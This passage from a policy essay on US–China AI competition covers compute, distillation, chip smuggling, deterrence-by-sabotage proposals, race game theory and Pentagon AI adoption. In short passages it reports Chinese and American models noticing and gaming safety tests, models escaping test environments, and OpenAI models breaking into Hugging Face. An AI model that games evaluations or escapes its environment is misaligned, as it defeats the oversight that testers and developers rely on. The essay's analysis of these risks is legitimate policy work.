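Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so these models distort the publicly measured gap only if one country's companies wait longer to release them. If an American company held a model back for three and a half months and a Chinese company held one back for one month, public scores would understate the American lead by two and a half months. The analyst scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer, partly because they test more thoroughly, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

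### Seven times the chips

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Huawei's biggest shortage is of fast memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of it in 2028, the company would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

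China has produced more energy than the United States every year since 2010, and TIME noted that this advantage could become critical if China gets more chips. For now, the shortage of chips limits how much of that energy its AI companies can use.

### How Chinese developers stay close

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh of the chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, attribute this to what China produces itself (chips, talent and data) and what it gets from the United States. The distinction matters because China would get less from the United States if American companies slowed down or guarded their work better.

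Chinese research is good, and in *America First*, mtslive credits Chinese companies with several techniques that American developers now use in their models. Published work has helped both countries. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017 and that OpenAI then overtook Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight model Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

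Chinese companies' distillation of American models is well documented, but its effect on their progress isn't. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

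That conclusion is hard to test from outside. Two Chinese companies' models improved unusually fast on one index from about autumn 2025, and scaling01 considered distillation as a possible cause. But following is easier than leading even without distillation, and the two companies stood out because they were the fastest-growing.

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

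Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first, about 530,000, adds up court cases and news reports of chips that went missing on the way to buyers, then allows for undetected smuggling. The second, about 700,000, is based on estimates of how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many each one sells. The full range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because Epoch had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. The largest case is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Many of the allegations Epoch counted are still unproven in court.

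Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, which American law generally permits. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, there is no cap on how much a customer can rent, even of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Nobody has published how much Chinese companies rent, and if the cloud companies track it, they don't seem to share the figure with the US government either.

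Stealing model weights would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief could run the leader's model immediately. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese developer obtaining a frontier model this way. Arbel and Tokson cite one known breach in which an intruder stole proprietary data from a major AI company, and warn that others may have gone unnoticed. They think American companies' security is often too weak to keep out a foreign government's best hackers.

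### What China is racing for

Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will strengthen the rest of the economy, and do not aim to achieve AGI. Their "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China stays close behind in models, works to catch up in chips and tries to win in applications.

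China has some of what it needs for this. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford's AI Index. Its models are also cheap. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a similarly capable American model on five of seven sets of problems.

Most of the leading Chinese models have spread quickly because anyone can download them. The House Homeland Security Committee found them widely used across the American economy and saw a Chinese state strategy to make other countries dependent on them. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on having the best models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. But a company whose model isn't the best has good commercial reasons to give it away, so openness doesn't prove that there is a government plan.

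The same doubt applies to China's interest in efficiency and applications. Brookings's *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this interest both to Beijing's priorities and to the limits on Chinese developers. If the priorities matter more, China might keep to its present course even with plenty of chips, but if the limits do, it would probably use extra chips to pursue frontier AI.

Chinese companies already behave as though they want to reach AGI. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, the most of any open-weight model so far. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of Alibaba in 2025. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim Tech Buzz China examined in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

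The Chinese government's goals are more mixed. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But when the United States lifted a ban on one of Nvidia's chips, the H20, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. If the government had wanted the best model as soon as possible, it would probably have taken every chip it could get, so it apparently cared more about building its own chip industry.

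Chinese companies seem to be racing American ones for the frontier as hard as their chips allow, while their government puts more weight on adoption and self-reliance. An American policymaker who assumes that Beijing is racing all-out to AGI may be preparing for the wrong contest. Private investment gives a similar impression, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. Those figures exclude China's state funding.

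### Is it a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson would object to the word "race" even if both governments were developing AI as fast as they could. AI development has no finish line, they argue, so the only way to win permanently would be to conquer the rival or otherwise stop it from ever doing AI research again, and anyone who has that in mind should say so openly.

Arbel and Tokson think that a leader helps its rivals advance, as OpenAI did when its o1 model showed that reasoning models worked. Being first also brings little lasting profit, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. They worry most that talk of a race will create one. When one country speeds up because it fears the other, the other sees a threat and speeds up too.

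A good reply to Arbel and Tokson starts from an exception they discuss. AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI, and then a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because each extra unit of computing power has usually produced less improvement than the last, and because shortages of hardware and electricity would eventually limit progress. But the United States has most of the hardware. If research depends increasingly on how many AI systems a country can run as researchers, a seven-to-one advantage in chips may matter more than ideas that leak.

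The trends in July gave this reply some support. Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, or 18 if Mythos Preview is excluded, while Z.ai's were gaining 16 and Moonshot's 14. But OpenAI's were also gaining only 14, so much of the difference between the American and Chinese rates comes from one company, and a few months of results could change it.

Leaks may also slow if American companies hold back their strongest models. Rivals copied o1's approach after OpenAI released it, but they can't distill a model that its developer keeps to itself, and they may not even know what it can do. Spies could still obtain what companies withhold. But the more companies hold back, the less we can infer about the future from Arbel and Tokson's examples from 2017 to 2025.

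Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line in sight and that a lead is worth only what a country can do with it. But they go too far in calling the race unreal. Companies and governments can rush because they fear one another, even without a finish line, and Arbel and Tokson's own warnings about safety depend on that rush.

### What China requires, and what its companies do

China regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, it has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The output must reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

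These rules mainly protect public order and the Communist Party's control of information. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, though an advanced system might first cause trouble there. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a Chinese standards committee, addresses catastrophic risks, including loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it is nonbinding guidance. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

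The companies' practices look weaker than those commitments. Few of the companies publish safety tests. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to attack software and networks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on.

Chinese models are becoming harder to test, as American ones have. The South China Morning Post reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing one nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

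On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

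Beijing could use such rules to stop a company from publishing a model that would help terrorists, or to keep Americans from getting a valuable model. The exemptions suggest that it doesn't want to end open-weight releases for now.

### Who would be less safe if China led?

A Chinese lead would leave the United States and its allies more exposed to Chinese spying and attack, for the reasons Anthropic gave about hacking. Chinese officials can make the same argument about an American lead, and two American companies' discovery of weaknesses in encryption gives them further reason to worry. A country allied with neither might prefer a Chinese lead if it came with free models, since it could run them without either government's permission. But it would still have to trust software it can't fully inspect. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in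 ways that ordinary tests miss. Remler (2026) argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the United States should neither ban such models nor ignore the risk.

If the world's best model had weak safeguards and anyone could download it, criminals and terrorists would probably benefit everywhere, including in China. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), a summary of the Center for New American Security's *Red Lines*, says that DeepSeek's R1, now an old model, scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. But a Chinese company in the lead might stop giving away its best models. Free models help a follower win users from a stronger competitor, while a leader needs them less and has more to lose by releasing them. The draft export controls would also make it easier for Beijing to block such releases.

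Chinese companies publish less about their testing, which is a reason to worry about loss of control. But the known escapes from test environments in 2026 involved American models, and neither country has shown that it could control a system much more capable than people. If Chinese and American models were equally likely to escape, people in both countries would face the same danger whichever country built such a system first.

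## Could the race provoke sabotage or war, or spread dangerous tools?

A race can be dangerous even if every developer tests its models carefully. A government that expects to lose might attack its rival's data centers, and companies competing for users might spread tools that criminals can use.

### The security dilemma

When a country strengthens its defenses, its neighbors often can't tell whether it is preparing to protect itself or to attack. If they arm in response, everyone may end up less safe, even though nobody wanted a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

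AI makes the problem worse because the same model can often be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in American software so that Americans can repair them can usually find flaws in Chinese software too. A model's abilities are also hard to judge from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities. Two governments could go to war, each believing it was stronger. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

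Even security measures can look threatening. If the United States moved its best models into guarded underground data centers, the weights would be harder to steal, but China might conclude that the Americans were building something they didn't want anyone to be able to stop.

A government may also treat a foreign company's work as the work of a state. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military writers consistently treated it as a sign of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

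### Would AI be decisive?

The security dilemma is most dangerous when a country fears that its rival will soon have a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get its way on everything important and to keep doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could provide such an advantage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a country with superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence.

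The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND published with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a nuclear-armed country can destroy an invader's cities even if its own army is losing. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To remove that protection, AI would have to help an attacker destroy all the weapons at once or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

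A disarming first strike and a perfect missile defense both look extremely difficult. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The target could add decoys, or keep its missile submarines in a large lake if the oceans became too easy to search. A country facing a perfect missile defense could smuggle in small nuclear bombs, as criminals smuggle drugs.

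Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that mainly speeds up weapons research, because building factories and training soldiers would still take time. It is less certain for AI far beyond anything people understand, and Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. A smaller advantage could matter too. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

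### Would a losing country attack?

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons will soon be useless has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

American leaders have given Chinese planners some reason to worry. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes an essay by Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

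The most worrying attack is a preventive one, in which a country tries to stop a rival before the rival becomes too strong. It could use hackers, saboteurs, assassins or missiles. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt this would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the project, and a missile strike could start a nuclear war. Mueller adds that China might see no point in attacking if it is content to follow close behind.

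But governments have taken such risks before. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a country might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there would be dangerous anyway, and an AI race would give both sides another reason not to back down.

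Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages competitors to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but competitors in a close race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

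### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

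Under MAIM, the rivals act before the superintelligence exists, whereas in nuclear deterrence a country promises to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but unlike Iran, the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons.

They believe countries would be tempted to sabotage one another in any case, and that clear warnings and agreed ways to check on one another would make this less chaotic. They also think sabotage is feasible, because large data centers are hard to hide and most AI companies have weak security.

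Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project ends up in much the same position as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that repeated sabotage would still slow the project, force its owners to spend money on protection, and push them toward less alarming methods. That is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival, but in making it they concede that the threat alone might not be enough.

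Another problem is deciding when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is a large group of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections there would be months or years to respond.

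It now looks at least as likely that a rival won't be able to tell when a company has crossed the line. Anthropic's business plan already depends on AI that helps to build its successors, and people's share of that work may shrink gradually, with no particular day that marks the change.

MAIM could also become more dangerous as security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, warn that if developers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, their rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But some defenses against foreign saboteurs also stop thieves, so a country that left itself open to sabotage might lose its model weights to criminals.

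### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a government program to build superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind this plan are also reasons to reject it. Its supporters think that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that China understands this. If so, China would see the program as a threat to its survival and might attack.

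The United States could avoid that risk in only three situations, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do. Then it isn't racing, and the United States has little reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because such a project would need a lot of electricity, chips and researchers.
- China thinks it can win. Then the race must be close, and neither country has time to be careful.

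A longer lead leaves a rival with less hope of winning by fair means, which is a problem for people who want the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it can take more care.

Katzke and Futerman also expect the winner to have trouble controlling what it builds. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so fast that nobody else could keep up, which would leave little time to make it safe. Even if the government did control it, the few officials in charge would have enough power to threaten American democracy.

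Katzke and Futerman's argument counts against an all-out race for a decisive advantage. They acknowledge that it is much weaker against the more common view that the United States should stay somewhat ahead in technology. If Fearon is right that AI won't be decisive, the two governments have less reason to race or to attack each other, but the danger remains if either believes AI will be decisive.

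Katzke and Futerman then ask whether both countries could hold back. They think the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

With these illustrative numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it should hold back only if it thought the chance was better than even. If racing alone were worth more than 10, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. The choice therefore depends heavily on how safe and valuable a government thinks victory would be. A verified agreement could help where the problem is distrust, but not where a government would rather win than have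 both sides hold back.

### Racing toward an expected disaster

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, describes a worse case, in which both countries race even though each expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Tan calls the conditions where this happens the "suicide region".

Suppose two countries are almost ready to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs 10. There is an 80 percent chance that it works, which brings the first country to deploy a prize worth 100 and the other nothing. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each country 500. These numbers are only for illustration, but they follow Tan's formulas:

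- The country that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.
- The country that waits while its rival deploys can expect −0.2 × 500 = −100.

Both results are bad, but going first is better by 70. Making the disaster twice as costly doesn't change that difference, because both countries suffer the disaster whichever of them causes it:

| | Disaster costs each country 500 | Disaster costs each country 1,000 |
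|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −130 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive. In Tan's model, waiting offers no protection.

A country that thinks its own AI is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of working, letting the rival go first is worth −150, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. In this case the severity of a disaster does matter, and a worse one makes the country race harder. The American companies that say they must win because their rivals are less careful use similar reasoning.

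The weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless. In the example, a country should wait if it sees more than a 70 percent chance that its rival will also hold back. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, that threshold falls to 35 percent. A greater danger can therefore restrain a race if each side sees some chance that the other will stop. Tan states that the model describes a race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers could lead countries to cooperate.

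Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would still go to the winner. OpenAI paused some of its work after its models broke into Hugging Face, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the pause was short and OpenAI is not a government.

One of Tan's remedies is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the example above, where a disaster means a loss of 500, the loser's share would have to be about 48 percent to stop countries from deploying before deployment was in their joint interest. The loser would also have to believe the promise.

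### Could the United States promise restraint?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this "restraint", and it is meant to protect Americans by giving other countries less reason to attack first.

They identify two obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that a promise made today has to hold after the United States becomes much stronger. A government that breaks its word now may lose allies and trade, but one with a decisive advantage might not care. The "type shift" problem is that intentions can change. A new president might ignore the promise, or the same officials might become more aggressive once they could get away with it.

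These problems weaken many of the usual ways to show good intentions. Public promises are easy to make, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to China. Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't help much, because an aggressive government would spend it too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding being attacked until it is ready.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would get back only if it kept its word, although the deposit might have to be enormous. They also suggest training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. A model that refused to help threaten another country's existence would in principle solve both problems, but users often get around refusals, and China would have to check that the United States had no secret model that lacked this training.

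Hendrycks and Khoja think such reassurance is hopeless, because Russia would never trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest agree only about a rival that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. A real government would have doubts about both. Until the rival caught up, the United States might only need to make an attack seem less worthwhile than waiting.

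That seems achievable in principle, but current American policy works against it. The United States officially seeks "global AI dominance" and would have to change that language before others took its promises of restraint seriously.

Other measures don't depend on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put less effort into winning or slowing the race and more into being able to withstand whatever happens. A country that can recover quickly from an attack is a less tempting target and has less reason to attack first.

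### How competition helps criminals

Fearon expects AI to threaten people's physical safety more through terrorists and other small groups than through a war between great powers. Competition adds to this danger because companies give away open-weight models to win users, and criminals can download them too.

They can also use models that companies keep on their own computers. A reseller opens accounts, perhaps under false names, and sells access to them. The developer may not know who is using an account, and if it closes one, the reseller can open another. Strict identity checks would help, but they cost money and might send honest customers to a competitor.

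On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count also includes breaches that didn't, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase AI caused. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October,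 as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen. So defenders mostly need to do what experts already recommend, such as installing updates promptly and protecting accounts with more than a password.

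But many organizations don't do these things, and criminals can launch far more attacks when attacks are cheap. Even defenses that stop 98 percent of attacks will let through eight times as many if the number of attacks rises eightfold.

The British agency was also describing the tools criminals have now. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, criminals could have something like today's best by the summer of 2027, and defenders have a head start on repairs until then.

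Biological weapons are a harder problem, because nobody can protect a population as quickly as a company can update its software. Fearon notes that terrorists would still have to produce and spread a pathogen, which is difficult, although they would have less to do if it spread easily from person to person. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate to keep such abilities away from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Restricting these abilities would be harder, because scientists use much of the same knowledge to develop medicines and vaccines.

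## Does faster military and government adoption make a country safer?

Defenders benefit from better AI only when they use it. The American lead in models doesn't help a hospital that can't install the software fixes those models make possible, or a military analyst who has to compare printouts from separate computer systems. This is a good reason for faster adoption, but an army can also start using AI before it has learned where the AI fails.

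### Why the best model isn't enough

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more power by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy than by inventing it. These technologies make many industries more productive, but the gains take decades to arrive because each industry has to redesign its work around them. A head start of a few years therefore matters less than having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the invention to factories and farms.

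In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most scientific industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits American firms' use of machine tools and interchangeable parts to make products from guns to bicycles, and the many mechanical engineers American colleges trained.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, apply Ding's argument to AI. They expect models slightly behind the frontier to bring large gains in most industries if firms use them widely. They think China, whose AI Plus initiative aims for such wide use, may be years ahead in achieving it. They also cite an MIT report that found 95 percent of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss, so the number of organizations using AI is a poor measure of how much they gain from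 it.

Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, so it's a poor guide to a near-term crisis. When Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to find security bugs, they benefited within a month, and a second-best model would probably have found fewer bugs.

Armed forces also differ in how well they can adopt a new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains this by how much money the technology costs and how much reorganization it requires, such as new training, commands and routes to promotion. A force that can't manage the reorganization may gain little from having invented the technology.

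In 1918, Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck. But for most of the next two decades its air force controlled the navy's aircraft, and many admirals saw carriers as support for their battleships. The American and Japanese navies changed more. From 1926, American law reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so pilots could hope to become admirals. By 1942 the American and Japanese navies were fighting battles in which the opposing ships never came within sight of each other, and Britain had fallen behind both.

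Money is a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft carriers, since anyone can rent a good model. If Horowitz is right, the hard part for the Pentagon will be changing how it works.

### What the Pentagon has ordered

The Pentagon's latest AI-acceleration strategy, which Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, is its third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In the memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, promised to become an "AI-first" force and announced seven "pace-setting projects". One will build AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

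Hegseth's remark that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" comes from this memo, and the press reported it accurately. He didn't define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk, but he backed the remark with specific orders:

- The department should be able to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, and his list of them includes testing and certification.
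- A new board will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

The Pentagon hasn't always moved that fast. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only at the end of August, after months of security testing. That missed the spirit of the 30-day target, but it also means that security checks were still happening.

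The Pentagon opened the website GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models, mainly for office work, and later added ChatGPT. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Officials quoted by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Both figures can be right only if the officials were counting different things.

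The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth proposed it on September 30, and an internal memo dated November 30 set a start date of October 1, 2027 (memo obtained by Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some of his existing powers if Congress didn't act.

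By Horowitz's reasoning, the planned command could matter more than GenAI.mil. The plan includes career fields for robotics specialists, much as the US Navy once created careers for its pilots. But the command doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say whether it will work.

### What officials have measured

Nearly all the GenAI.mil figures count users, which doesn't show whether the work got better. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes one use that officials were proud of. Producing a report in an hour instead of a week saves time if the report is accurate, but if it isn't, Congress gets worse information sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* similarly forecasts that AI will cut some contract work from weeks to hours.

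The better evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military find and strike targets. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. AI marks possible targets, and the software suggests which aircraft or unit could hit each one. Users can then order the strike from the same screen. These steps used to require eight or nine separate systems.

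In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This comparison is the clearest measure of labor saved, but an exercise is easier than a war, and a targeting team in 2023 would have had better computers than one in 2003 even without Maven.

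Much of the saving may come from combining the data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the program, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. An army could cut much of that gathering time with ordinary software, without AI.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September.

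These figures measure speed, not how many of the 13,000 targets were the right ones or how much closer the strikes brought the United States to its aims. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers risked using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

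Public figures on accuracy are scarce. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon hasn't published newer figures to show by how much.

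Figures on civilian deaths are even harder to interpret. Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia in December 2017. In the two years before, the monitoring group Airwars attributed 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths to American forces. In the two years after, it attributed 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths to them (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third.

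Those numbers don't show that AI caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm to civilians. That is a fair reading, and it counts against those who promised that Maven would reduce such harm.

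The military may not know either. In 2024 an official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted to one civilian casualty in those strikes, according to Airwars. But Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the Pentagon can't compare those strikes with the others.

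### Ten false alarms for each real threat

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose an AI system correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of harmless vehicles, and it examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 99 of the threats, but it also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless vehicles, which is 999. There are about ten false alarms for each true one.

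| Out of 100,000 vehicles | If 1 in 1,000 is a threat | If 1 in 10 is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 10,000 |
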